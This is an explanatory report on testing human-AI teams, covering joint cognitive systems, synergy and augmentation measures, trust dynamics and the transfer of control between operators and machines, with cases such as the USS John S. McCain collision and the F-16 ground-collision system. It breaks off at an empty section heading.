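# Testing Human-AI Teams: Delegation, Supervision and Social Intelligence

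## Joint cognitive systems and what it means to test one

A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine treated as one unit that takes in a situation, decides and acts. Researchers judge the unit by what it gets done, then ask about its parts. Examples include a pilot with an autopilot and a radiologist reading scans with a program that marks suspicious spots. The idea comes from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of human-factors research that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out in a 1983 paper. Computers were then moving into control rooms. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, names the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant among the failures that gave rise to the field. Designers' models at the time were mostly linear, and some treated people as fairly simple information processors.

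Hollnagel calls a system cognitive if it can control what it does, as people, organisations and certain machines can. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of them cognitive. This definition covers a person with any artefact, but Baxter explains that in practice researchers keep to more difficult cases, where the machine needs more than a simple action to get a response, behaves in partly unpredictable ways, or runs a process that moves at its own pace whether or not the user is ready. What counts as part of the joint system depends on the system's purpose and on what the analyst wants to know. A study of landings might include one pilot and one cockpit, while a study of runway collisions might include the control tower and every aircraft on the ground.

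*Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of the founding paper, observes that operators work from a model of the machine and that the machine also has an image of the operator, which consists of the designer's assumptions. For example, the designer of an alarm that sounds for two seconds assumes that someone will notice it in that time. This matters for testers because, if the actual operators differ from the ones the designer had in mind, the machine can meet its specification and the pair can still fail.

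### Judging the pair instead of the program

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagined a computer consultant of a kind that AI developers were then building. The user opens a session, the program asks for data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Developers judged such a program by whether its solutions were usually correct. Woods pointed out that this design leaves the person to fetch data for the machine and filter out its bad answers, and supports the filtering poorly. The person is also responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the solution. Some users will then find grounds to reject everything, and others will stop overriding the program because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods proposed redefining the system as the person plus the machine, and counting it as effective when the two together do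 better than either could alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the two yardsticks can differ. If a program answers a share p of cases correctly, and the user corrects a share h of its errors but wrongly overrides a share f of its right answers, the pair gets p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h of the cases right. This beats the program alone only if h is more than p/(1 − p) times f. With a program that is right 90% of the time, the user must be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. At 99% the ratio must exceed 99, so a user who improved on the weaker program can make the stronger one's results worse, even if h and f stay the same.

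In real users, h and f vary. Woods cites analyses of an automated detector that passes its verdicts to a human decision maker. The pair could perform well above or well below the detector alone, depending mainly on how readily the detector raised an alarm and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. Testing the detector by itself would not reveal these effects.

A National Academies report advising the US Air Force, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), takes the same view. It says that evaluators judge a human-AI system in use by how well the people using it perform their tasks. It counts the combination as a success if it beats the human alone, the AI alone, or the previous version of the combination. Any of these would count, but beating the previous version is much easier than beating both the human and the AI alone. The committee found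 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to devise such measures of success, and it conceded that AI models often do worse at first than the non-AI systems they are meant to replace.

Practice has been slow to follow. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) write in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that the field has concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technical artefact and neglected how it fits in with its operators. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operation.

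### What testers do

Test and evaluation means planning and gathering evidence on whether a system works as intended, then drawing a judgement from it. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) is a guide to it written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. On their account, a tester has to identify the tasks the system is for, outcomes that can serve as measures, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a set of test points. A test point is one combination of conditions, such as a night landing in a crosswind with a tired pilot. Nobody can try every combination, and adding a person to the system creates many more, so testers pick points that let them infer how the system would perform at the others.

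An average over test points can mislead. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* describes an operator who is told that her machine is 90% accurate. If the machine failed in all ten foggy trials out of a hundred and in no others, the figure would be true but useless to her on a foggy night. She needs the results for each condition so that she knows when to rely on the machine and when to do the work herself.

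Testing has two broad stages. Developmental testing happens while engineers can still change the design. Testers look for faults and check the machine against its specification, often in a laboratory or simulator. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense has guidance on AI for each stage. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the first. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the policy for operational tests, and its companion, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), supplies procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

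For operational tests of cybersecurity, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and a representative environment, which may include maintainers, the help desk, training and tactics as well as hardware and software. This is close to a joint cognitive system with a wide boundary. But if real users first work with the machine at the operational stage, when its design is already settled, a poor fit between them is expensive to correct.

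Any such test also presupposes a concept of operations, the plan for who does what, when and under what conditions once the system is in use. The same drone is part of one joint system when an operator watches only that drone, and part of a different one when the operator watches twenty. However, Porter and colleagues report, from sources they do not name, that troops leave behind, switch off or ignore many pieces of fielded equipment despite plans that require their use. A tester who takes the concept of operations as given may therefore test the system in a way that nobody uses it.

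### When a machine counts as a teammate

Every operator with a machine forms a joint cognitive system. Far fewer of these pairs are teams, and the difference decides how much there is to test. Porter and colleagues recommend three conditions for a true teammate:

- Each member can influence the situation that the other has to deal with.
- Both work towards a common higher-level goal.
- They coordinate, so that each alters its actions or decisions in view of what the other does.

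A pair that fails one of these may still cause trouble, but testers can handle it by other means. Two machines with unrelated goals can get in each other's way, which IDA treats as a problem of accidental interaction. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), also from IDA, describes a person searching one section of a conflict zone while a machine searches the other. They share a goal but are not a team. Members can coordinate without talking or making a joint plan, as long as one treats the other's actions as part of the problem it has to solve. OpenAI Five, a set of game-playing programs, came to coordinate this way without being explicitly trained to do so.

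A tool, by contrast, handles inputs instead of goals. Wojton and colleagues add that it needs direct instruction and completes only the functions assigned to it.

Porter and colleagues apply their conditions to an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft and conclude that it is a tool, although it looks like a teammate because it does things a human wingman does. It keeps formation with a human pilot's aircraft, engages the targets that the pilot selects and warns of threats. They compare its formation flying to that of a tethered glider carrying extra weapons. Selecting a target for it is, in their view, one step beyond selecting a target for a missile that needs no further guidance, and its threat alert resembles an ordinary missile warning. The pilot uses the aircraft to pursue the mission.

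The verdict is right, I think most readers would grant, but the three conditions do not contribute equally to it.

The aircraft does not share a goal with the pilot, although it affects the pilot's situation and adjusts to the pilot's every turn, which should count as some coordination on the loose reading of the term. A tester can look for a shared goal by observing whether the machine drops its assigned task when circumstances change and another task would serve the mission better. The imaginary aircraft would keep holding formation, unlike the football guard in Porter and colleagues' example, who picks up a fumbled ball and runs although his job is to block.

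The classification changes how much testers have to examine. For the tool, they check how well it holds formation, hits the targets the pilot selects and gives warning. For a true teammate, they would have to test how well it performs all the mission's tasks and how it chooses which one to pursue, across the decisions its partners might make.

In 2020 Porter and colleagues judged that many systems then claiming to involve human-machine teaming, and most AI-enabled and autonomous systems, were better described as tools. This was expert judgement and did not rest on a count of systems. Three years later the National Academies committee likewise found that the Department of Defense had so far concentrated on AI that augments people. Both statements concern military systems of their time, so the conditions have to be applied afresh to each newer machine. That includes conversational systems,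 whose manner can suggest a partner whether or not they meet those conditions.

### The operator's relation to each task

Calling a machine a tool or a teammate does not specify how much of the work the person still does. Porter and colleagues distinguish five arrangements, and a tester has something different to find out about each.

| Relation | Who does what | Example | What the tester needs to know |
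|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the loop | The person chooses and acts with the machine's help | An analyst picks from a machine's list of likely targets | Does the machine convey what the person needs and leave out the rest? |
| Operator on the loop | The machine does the task; the person watches and may step in | A driver watches a car that steers itself | Can the person tell when to step in? |
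| Operator starts the loop | The person gives an order and then pays the task no attention | A fire-and-forget missile | Does the machine begin the task that the person meant? |
| Operator out of the loop | The person has no part in the task | A controller trims an engine's fuel flow | How well does the machine do the task alone? |
| Machine on the loop | The machine monitors the task and takes over under certain conditions | A system that pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground | Does it take over at the right moments, and not too often? |

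These relations belong to tasks, and a single system usually contains several. A fighter pilot may steer by hand while the ground-collision system is ready to take over, fire a missile that needs no further attention, and monitor an automatic search for threats. Whether a human is in the loop therefore has to be asked separately for each task. The answer also depends on the level at which the task is described. A commander who orders a patrol and turns to other work has started the loop for the patrol, even if an operator is watching each aircraft that flies it.

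A tester also cannot determine the relation between operator and machine from the design alone. Porter and colleagues classify a machine with an inattentive supervisor as one whose operator only started the loop, whatever the concept of operations calls for. Operators can also end up more involved than planned, as when designers mean to relieve them of a task entirely but the operators then spend the time watching the machine do it.

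### A search-and-rescue team

Wojton and colleagues describe a team that illustrates all of these distinctions. After a building collapses, an autonomous drone flies overhead to look for survivors. When it finds a survivor, it alerts a robot on the ground, which pulls the person from the rubble and carries them to a human medic for treatment.

This team can meet all three of IDA's conditions. The drone's finds determine where the robot goes next, and the robot's deliveries determine whom the medic can treat. They all share the goal of saving as many people as possible and reaching the most seriously injured first. They coordinate if the robot changes its route when the medic reports a full treatment area, or if the drone leaves its search to find the robot a safer path. Without such adjustments, the machines would only be tools. A drone that flies a fixed grid and signals whenever it detects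 a warm body would still be useful, and it would be much easier to test.

The medic's role differs from task to task. Treatment keeps the medic in the loop, while the search might need only an order at the start. If the medic can watch the robot's camera feed and stop the robot, the medic is on the loop for the carrying, at least until the next patient needs their full attention. The drone could also monitor the rubble and order everyone back when it shifts, which would put a machine on the loop.

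The unit to test depends on the question. Testing the robot alone can show whether it can lift a person without causing further injury, but finding out whether survivors reach treatment in time requires testing all three together. The test points might combine heavy dust, failing light, a weak radio link and more casualties than one medic can treat.

Wojton and colleagues write that a tester would then have to evaluate how the drone decides where to search, how it communicates with the robot and how the robot responds, in what order the medic treats people, and how the three direct their efforts towards the worst injured as circumstances change. They add that machines in a team may assign tasks to themselves or, implicitly, to the human. When the robot sets a survivor down in front of the medic, it has in effect given the medic a job. Suppose the medic is treating a sprained wrist while someone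 with a crushed leg waits in the rubble. The drone may have ranked the two survivors wrongly, the robot may have fetched whoever was nearest, or the medic may have treated whoever arrived without asking who was still waiting.

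## Why a human-machine team is harder to test than its parts

When the medic treats a sprained wrist while a worse casualty waits, the tester has to work out who or what is to blame. But the tester must first decide which situations to test.

### How 50 test points become 1,800

Suppose that 50 test points give a fair picture of a machine working alone. Adding an operator introduces three more variables. The pair could divide authority in four ways: the machine only advises, acts once the operator approves, acts unless the operator objects, or acts without asking. The operator could be a novice, a regular user, or a specialist used to doing the job by hand. Operators also differ in their history with the machine. They may have never used it, seen it succeed for months, or watched it fail badly last week. Crossing these variables gives 50 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,800 test points. At ten runs each,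 the tester needs 18,000 runs instead of 500, and nearly all of them take somebody's working time.

People are also harder to reuse in tests than machines. Testers can restore a machine to its starting state after each run, but they can't erase an operator's memory of watching it fail, so each person can be tested as a newcomer only once.

The tester can use fewer points if the factors don't interact, for example if a novice lowers the team's score by the same small amount whatever the conditions and whoever holds authority. The tester can then try the machine's 50 points under one arrangement and add seven to measure the other options (three for authority, two for type of operator and two for history), for a total of 57. But a novice might do well when approving the machine's advice and badly when the machine hands back control in an emergency, and then results from only 57 points would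 be misleading.

Even the 50 points for the machine alone may be optimistic. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) describe a "state-space explosion", a rapid growth in the number of possible combinations of current inputs, memory contents, mission and available actions. They conclude that nobody could test even a representative sample of these states for an advanced autonomous system. The number grows faster still when a machine shares perceiving, reasoning and choosing with a person. They exempt simpler machines such as anti-lock brakes, which compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold and can be tested by ordinary methods.

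### Why random sampling does not rescue the tester

Pollsters can learn roughly what a country thinks by questioning a thousand people because they know who belongs to the population and can correct for groups that the sample missed. To test a system on a few hundred randomly drawn situations, a tester would similarly need to know how often each situation will come up in use. Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems this distribution is likely to be unknown, even when no adversary is trying to create awkward cases.

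A team's failure rate in real use is the sum of *w* × *r* over all kinds of situation, where *w* is the share of each kind in real use and *r* is the rate at which the team fails in it. A test that draws situations in different shares, *v*, estimates the sum of *v* × *r* instead. Suppose the team fails in 1% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. A test in which 5% of cases are hard would give a failure rate of about 2.5%, but if 40% of cases in real use are hard, the true rate is 12.6%. Testing more cases in the same shares would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

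In a human-machine team, the operator partly determines what share of the machine's cases are hard. An operator who comes to trust the machine may start giving it harder cases, and that share can then rise from 5% to 40% even though neither the software nor the environment has changed.

Testers don't need the shares if they report a failure rate for each kind of case. This works only for kinds that somebody has thought of, and a few runs can represent a whole kind only if performance changes gradually within it. Sparrow and colleagues expect highly nonlinear responses, where a small change in input produces a large change in output. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give the very simple example of a light that turns green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise. Testers who tried readings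 of 40% and 60% would see a steady light both times and miss the flickering around 50%, where an operator would find the light most confusing.

Rare disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million runs without one, all under conditions representative of real use. Sparrow and colleagues point out that testing can't establish such low probabilities for explosive devices either, and that the armed forces field them based on analysis. For autonomous systems, they recommend a similar argument from all the available evidence, and tools that search for trouble spots.

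### Trust alters the thing under test

An operator's trust in the machine changes during the test, although the calculations so far have treated a history of trust as a fixed condition. Porter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which trust affects the operator's decisions, and those decisions affect what the machine decides next. The operator sees the result and may then trust the machine more or less.

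In an invented example, a machine gets nine out of ten tasks right, and its operator, working by hand, gets 80% right. The operator delegates every task until the machine makes its first mistake, then does the rest by hand. The team can expect 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4 correct answers if the mistake comes on the second task, and 8 + 0.8 = 8.8 if it comes on the ninth. This difference comes entirely from the order of the tasks, since the machine and the operator are equally good in both cases.

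The machine in this example doesn't react to the operator. If it offered less advice to anyone who kept ignoring it, the operator who saw the early mistake would see few of its later correct answers and have little reason to reconsider. A second operator with the same machine might happen to see correct answers first and end up delegating nearly everything, so an average over the two teams would not describe either of them.

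A tester also can't assume that a given fault always pushes operators in the same direction. Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers, but a controller can't understand the recommendation in the time available. The example was prompted by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. If the fault keeps occurring, some controllers may stop looking at the recommendations and lose the benefit of the good ones. Others may accept them without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues say the fault could come from data at the edge of what the AI can handle, or from a sequence that keeps changing with small changes in the input. Because they analyzed an invented system on paper, testers can use their work to decide what to look for, but not to estimate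 how often real controllers would react in either way.

### Working out who made the mistake

In the collapsed building, the rescue robot drives past a survivor lying a few metres from the medic. If the robot were working alone, the tester would record an error. In a team, the robot may have left the survivor because it predicted that the medic would walk over, which might have been the best choice if the medic was free. Porter and colleagues make the same point about any task that a machine teammate leaves undone. To tell a bad decision from a reasonable guess about the partner, testers need either a machine designed to explain its choices or a very large amount of analysis afterwards.

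It is hard enough to locate a fault when the division of work is clear. Sparrow and colleagues take the case of a radar that detects targets and a cueing system that draws the operator's attention to them. The operator keeps missing one type of threat. They list these possible reasons:

- The radar does not detect the threat.
- The software detects it but classifies it wrongly.
- The software classifies it correctly but concludes that no cue is needed.
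- The software picks a poor way of alerting the operator.
- The operator overlooks the cue.

Several of these can be true at once, and each has further causes, such as a coding error, unsuitable training data, a cluttered display or poor operator training. In every case, the score sheet shows only that a threat was present and there was no response. To tell the causes apart, testers need a record of the software's conclusions at each stage and of what the operator noticed. Designers can build software to log its internal states. People are harder to instrument because, as Porter and colleagues note, the reasons they are aware of don't always match the ones that drove their decision.

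A human-machine team can fail even when neither member chose badly. Sparrow and colleagues describe a situation with several workable plans, in which the machine follows one and the human another. Two people have the same problem when they meet in a corridor and both step to the same side. Each plan would have worked if both partners had followed it, so it would be a mistake to retrain the human or rewrite the software as if one of them had made a bad choice.

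When diagnosing a fault, testers also have to establish whether it can be repaired. Making the radar less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more slow-moving targets. The best setting depends on what the operator can do with the alarms, so testers can't find it by examining the radar alone.

### When a good result hides a failing member

Testers need to diagnose a team's successes as well as its failures. Porter and colleagues warn that an excellent partner can carry a weak one to victory, and that a poor partner can drag a good one to defeat. Testers can't tell which has happened from individual scores. A basketball point guard may score little and still make teammates' points possible, and a wingman with few kills may have made the leader's kills possible. Statisticians have methods for dividing the credit, but testers first have to recognize that the team's score alone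 doesn't show who contributed what.

A team that wins in spite of its machine may also stop winning when conditions change. Volkova (2026), in *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness*, argues that a mismatch between the machine's objectives and the team's can go unnoticed in routine operation and cause catastrophic failure under stress. This is her reason for building a simulation, not yet a result from it. For example, an operator who corrects the machine's errors when there is time could let them through when overloaded.

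Two simple measures at least show whether a team is worth having:

- **Synergy** is the team's score minus the score of its better member working alone.
- **Augmentation** is the team's score minus the human's score working alone.

Suppose the human gets 80% of cases right, the AI gets 85% and the team gets 82%. Augmentation, the team's gain over the human alone, is +2 points. Synergy, its gain over the better of the two alone, is −3. A vendor who says the AI improves human performance and a critic who says the human makes the AI worse would both be right. The useful measure is augmentation if the human must stay in charge for legal or ethical reasons, and synergy if the buyer can let the AI work alone.

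The human may also have done useful work despite the −3. Out of 100 cases, the human might have corrected five of the AI's 15 errors and spoiled eight of its 85 right answers, since 85 + 5 − 8 = 82. If each of the five errors would have killed a patient and each of the eight spoiled answers only led to an extra scan, most hospitals would keep the human. The team could also improve. If the human and the AI make their mistakes independently, both are wrong in only 3% of cases (0.20 × 0.15), so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 97% of the time.

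### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured both quantities across 106 experiments with 370 results. They registered their plan in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

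The combinations usually beat the human alone but did worse than the better of the two members. Average augmentation was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), and average synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The augmentation figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI helped people. They found no such signs for synergy.

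The averages combine very different kinds of task. Synergy was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. The creation figure is based on only 34 results, and its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. So there is good evidence that synergy was higher for creation tasks than for decision tasks, but weaker evidence that creation tasks produced any synergy.

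Synergy differed more depending on which member was better alone. It was +0.46 when the human was better and −0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. The table adds two of that study's results to the invented example above.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Synergy | Augmentation |
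|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 85% | 82% | −3 | +2 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 | +14 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI. The figures fit this. If human and AI errors were independent, a team that always knew which of the two to believe would score about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The real teams scored 5 points lower on the birds and 19 points lower on the reviews. The experiments did not measure that judgement separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

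Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 is far too uncertain to rely on. The meta-analysis therefore mostly covers systems in which an AI advises and a person decides, and it provides little evidence about other arrangements a tester might face.

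Testers who use the synergy measure also need to be careful with its baseline, which is the higher of the two members' scores. When the members are close in ability, luck helps decide which one scores higher in a given trial, and the higher score tends to slightly overstate that member's ability. With few runs, this makes synergy look worse than it is.

Every AI system in these experiments dates from before July 2023, and current ones are much more capable, so the effect sizes should not be applied to them. If AI now beats unaided people at more tasks, more teams will fall into the group that did worse than the AI alone, unless people have become better at knowing when to defer. Later evidence gives a reason for caution about creation tasks, where newer generative systems are most used. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study by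 METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, in which software developers with access to AI tools took 19% longer over their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. Measured in time, augmentation was negative on the kind of open-ended work where the meta-analysis had pointed towards gains. The finding concerns speed and the tools of its day, so it can't settle how developers fare now, but a tester who had relied on the developers' own estimates would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

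### Changing only the human's place in the system

The experiments in the meta-analysis differ in their machines, tasks and participants, so it is hard to isolate the effect of how a team divides its work. Singh and Szajnfarber isolated it in a simulation where an uncrewed ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads, some of them mined. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies the road as clear or not, and one of them chooses the route. The AI is faster than the human, but its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain, while the human's is steadier. Singh and Szajnfarber kept the AI's technical performance constant and changed only who classified, who chose the route, and who could overrule whom.

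*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, an undated set of slides by Singh and Szajnfarber, gives figures for a simple case. The AI takes one minute to classify a road, and the human takes 30. Driving a road takes 20 minutes, plus 40 if there is a mine to clear. When the two work together, the human spends five minutes checking the AI's confidence and takes over the classification if it is 50% or lower.

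| Arrangement | Average time | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
| Human approves the AI's classification | 101.8 minutes | 0.0 |
| Human alone | 212 minutes | 0.0 |

Another slide gives 137 minutes for the human alone, but this doesn't change the ranking. By the definition above, the mixed team has no synergy, because it is 26 minutes slower than the AI and only matches the human on mine strikes. Yet a commander who wants a quick crossing with no mine strikes would choose it over both. Synergy depends on how performance is scored, so when a team has two goals, testers need a rule for trading one against the other before they can calculate synergy.

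The 2025 version compared more arrangements and varied the map size, terrain, mine density and both members' confidence. The arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map while keeping mine density and confidence the same considerably changed how some arrangements compared with others. The 57-point shortcut would therefore fail in this simulation, because a tester who compared arrangements on a small map could pick the wrong one for a large map.

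However, no people took part, and the simulated humans follow rules that Singh and Szajnfarber wrote. In one arrangement, the human demands less confidence from the AI after each correct classification and 20% more after the vehicle hits a mine. Real operators may regain trust faster or not regain it at all. Statistical significance also means less in a simulation than in a trial, because it is easy to do enough runs to make even a small effect significant. The result shows that rearranging a team can change its performance when the AI stays the same, but not how large the change would be with real operators or which arrangement they would handle best.

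Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, describes the same simulation and reports that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust between human and AI. It presents such simulations as a way to choose which arrangements to test with people. Using them to rule out two of the four divisions of authority would cut the 1,800 test points to 900 before testers recruited any operators. But if the rules misdescribe the operators, testers may discard an arrangement that the operators would have used well.

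## Delegating authority to the machine and taking it back

A simulation can compare four fixed divisions of authority, but in real use the division often changes during the job. A pilot switches the autopilot on for the cruise and off for a difficult landing, and a self-steering car returns control to the driver when the lane markings end. Delegation of authority means giving the machine the right to decide or act on a task within stated limits. Reacquisition means that the operator takes the task back, whether the operator or the machine starts the transfer. Testers have to examine the transfer itself because a human and a machine can perform well under either division of authority and still crash in the seconds it takes to switch.

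### The steps of a transfer

A complete transfer has six steps, whether control passes to the machine or to the person.

| Step | What happens | What can fail | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Something makes a transfer necessary or useful | Nobody detects the condition, or a false alarm starts a needless transfer | When the condition arose and when either side detected it; misses and false alarms |
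| Offer | One side offers the task or asks for it | The other side misses the signal or can't tell which task it concerns | Time and form of the signal; whether the receiver noticed it |
| Acceptance | The receiver takes the task or declines it | No reply comes, or the receiver takes a task by accident | Reply time, refusals, timeouts and accidental takeovers |
| Briefing | The receiver learns the current state of the task | The information is missing, out of date or too long to absorb | What the receiver can correctly report about the situation |
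| Confirmation | Both sides establish who now holds the task | Both think they hold it, or each thinks the other does | Each side's belief about who is in control, compared with the system's log |
| Return | Control goes back once the reason for the transfer has passed | It goes back too early, too late or in the middle of a manoeuvre | The state of the task at the return, and any further transfer soon afterwards |

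Confirmation is easy to leave out because a transfer can look complete without it. To avoid confusion, pilots who share a cockpit say aloud who has the controls, and the other pilot repeats it. Between a person and a machine, the most dangerous mistake is for the operator to believe that the machine still controls a task when it has already stopped. If both are trying to steer, the operator will at least feel the machine's inputs, but if neither is steering, the first sign of trouble may be the hazard itself. In a simulator, testers can stop the run shortly after a transfer and ask the operator who controls each task. They should do this only in some runs, since operators who expect the question will check more often than they would at work.

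### The loss of steering on the USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. According to the US Navy's report on the accident, the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and set the speed at the same time. The captain told him to keep steering and ordered another sailor, at the next console, to take over the throttles. While transferring the throttles, the crew also moved the steering to the second console without anyone noticing.

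The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The steering still worked, but control had moved to the other console. The transfer had also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to swing left. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller, because the two throttles were no longer linked. The right propeller stayed at the old speed for another 68 seconds, pushing the ship further left, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The crew regained the steering at another station about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid a collision that killed ten sailors.

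The captain had a good reason for the transfer, and his order named the right task. The transfer went wrong at acceptance, when the second console took over a task he had not meant to hand over, and nobody then confirmed who controlled each task. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the crew was steering in a backup manual mode that allowed one console to take control unilaterally.

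This transfer was between people, and the machine only routed their commands. Testers who tried each console separately would still have found nothing wrong. To find the fault, they would have had to put a busy crew in the backup mode, order the transfer of one of two tasks, and then ask everyone on the bridge who was steering.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control without asking the pilot first, because the pilot may be unconscious. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the system waits until the last moment for a safe recovery, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 the Air Force released footage of a student who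 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived until the system pulled it up, and the student regained consciousness and took over again.

The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, their second that it not get in the pilot's way, and their third that it prevent a crash. This order makes sense because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept taking over. It also explains why the system waits so long before taking over. Testers therefore have to fly two sets of test points. In one, an alert pilot flies low and maneuvers hard while the testers count unwanted takeovers. In the other, nobody corrects a dive, and the testers measure how much height remains after the system recovers the aircraft.

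The system also makes it easy for the pilot to take back control. A pilot who has just regained consciousness can absorb very little, but needs almost no briefing to take over an aircraft that is climbing with its wings level. Designers of other machines could likewise bring the task to a simple, stable state before handing it back.

Later flight tests gave the machine far more to do. In 2023 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the software's flying, but it provides no data on how well a pilot could take back control.

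### Fixed levels, adjustable autonomy and EASA's classes

Most descriptions of shared authority go back to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts and then informs the person always, only on request, or only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it ignores the person. The four divisions of authority used for the 1,800 test points correspond to levels 4, 5, 6, and 7 or above.

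A single number can't describe a machine that gathers information by itself but needs approval to act. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore revised the scheme in 2000 to rate four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These ratings still don't describe how a system changes from one level to another. For example, two cars may both move between level 7 and level 1, but one gives the driver ten seconds' warning and the other gives none.

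*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) defines adjustable autonomy as entities varying their own autonomy according to the situation, typically by transferring decisions to human users. A machine designed this way needs a rule for when to transfer a decision, and testers have to test that rule as well as the machine's performance at each level of autonomy.

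Regulators need categories that applicants can claim and inspectors can check. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into four levels, 0 to 3, by the relation between the system and its user. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, lists the subclasses of levels 1 to 3. The last column of the table below adds the transfer of authority that testers can examine in each class.

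| EASA class | Relation | Transfer to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | None |
| 1A and 1B | AI assists the user; in 1B it helps with decisions | None formally, though a user may adopt advice without checking it |
| 2A | Person and AI cooperate | The user hands over an agreed task and takes it back |
| 2B | Person and AI collaborate | Either side may prompt a new division of work during the job |
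| 3A | AI decides and acts; a person can override it | The override, perhaps from a distance |
| 3B | AI decides and acts; no person can override it | The machine's own fallback when it reaches its limits |

The distinction between 2A and 2B matters most for testing. In EASA's usage, a cooperating (2A) system follows a task allocation fixed in advance, while a collaborating (2B) system shares an understanding of the situation with the user and can adjust the allocation in real time. Testers can therefore list every transfer of authority in a 2A system beforehand, but they can't do this for a 2B system and have to sample transfers much as they sample situations.

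These classes are still developing. EASA's proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. EASA's formal rulemaking is less advanced. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, the first proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and a second, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

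### When the machine should stop waiting

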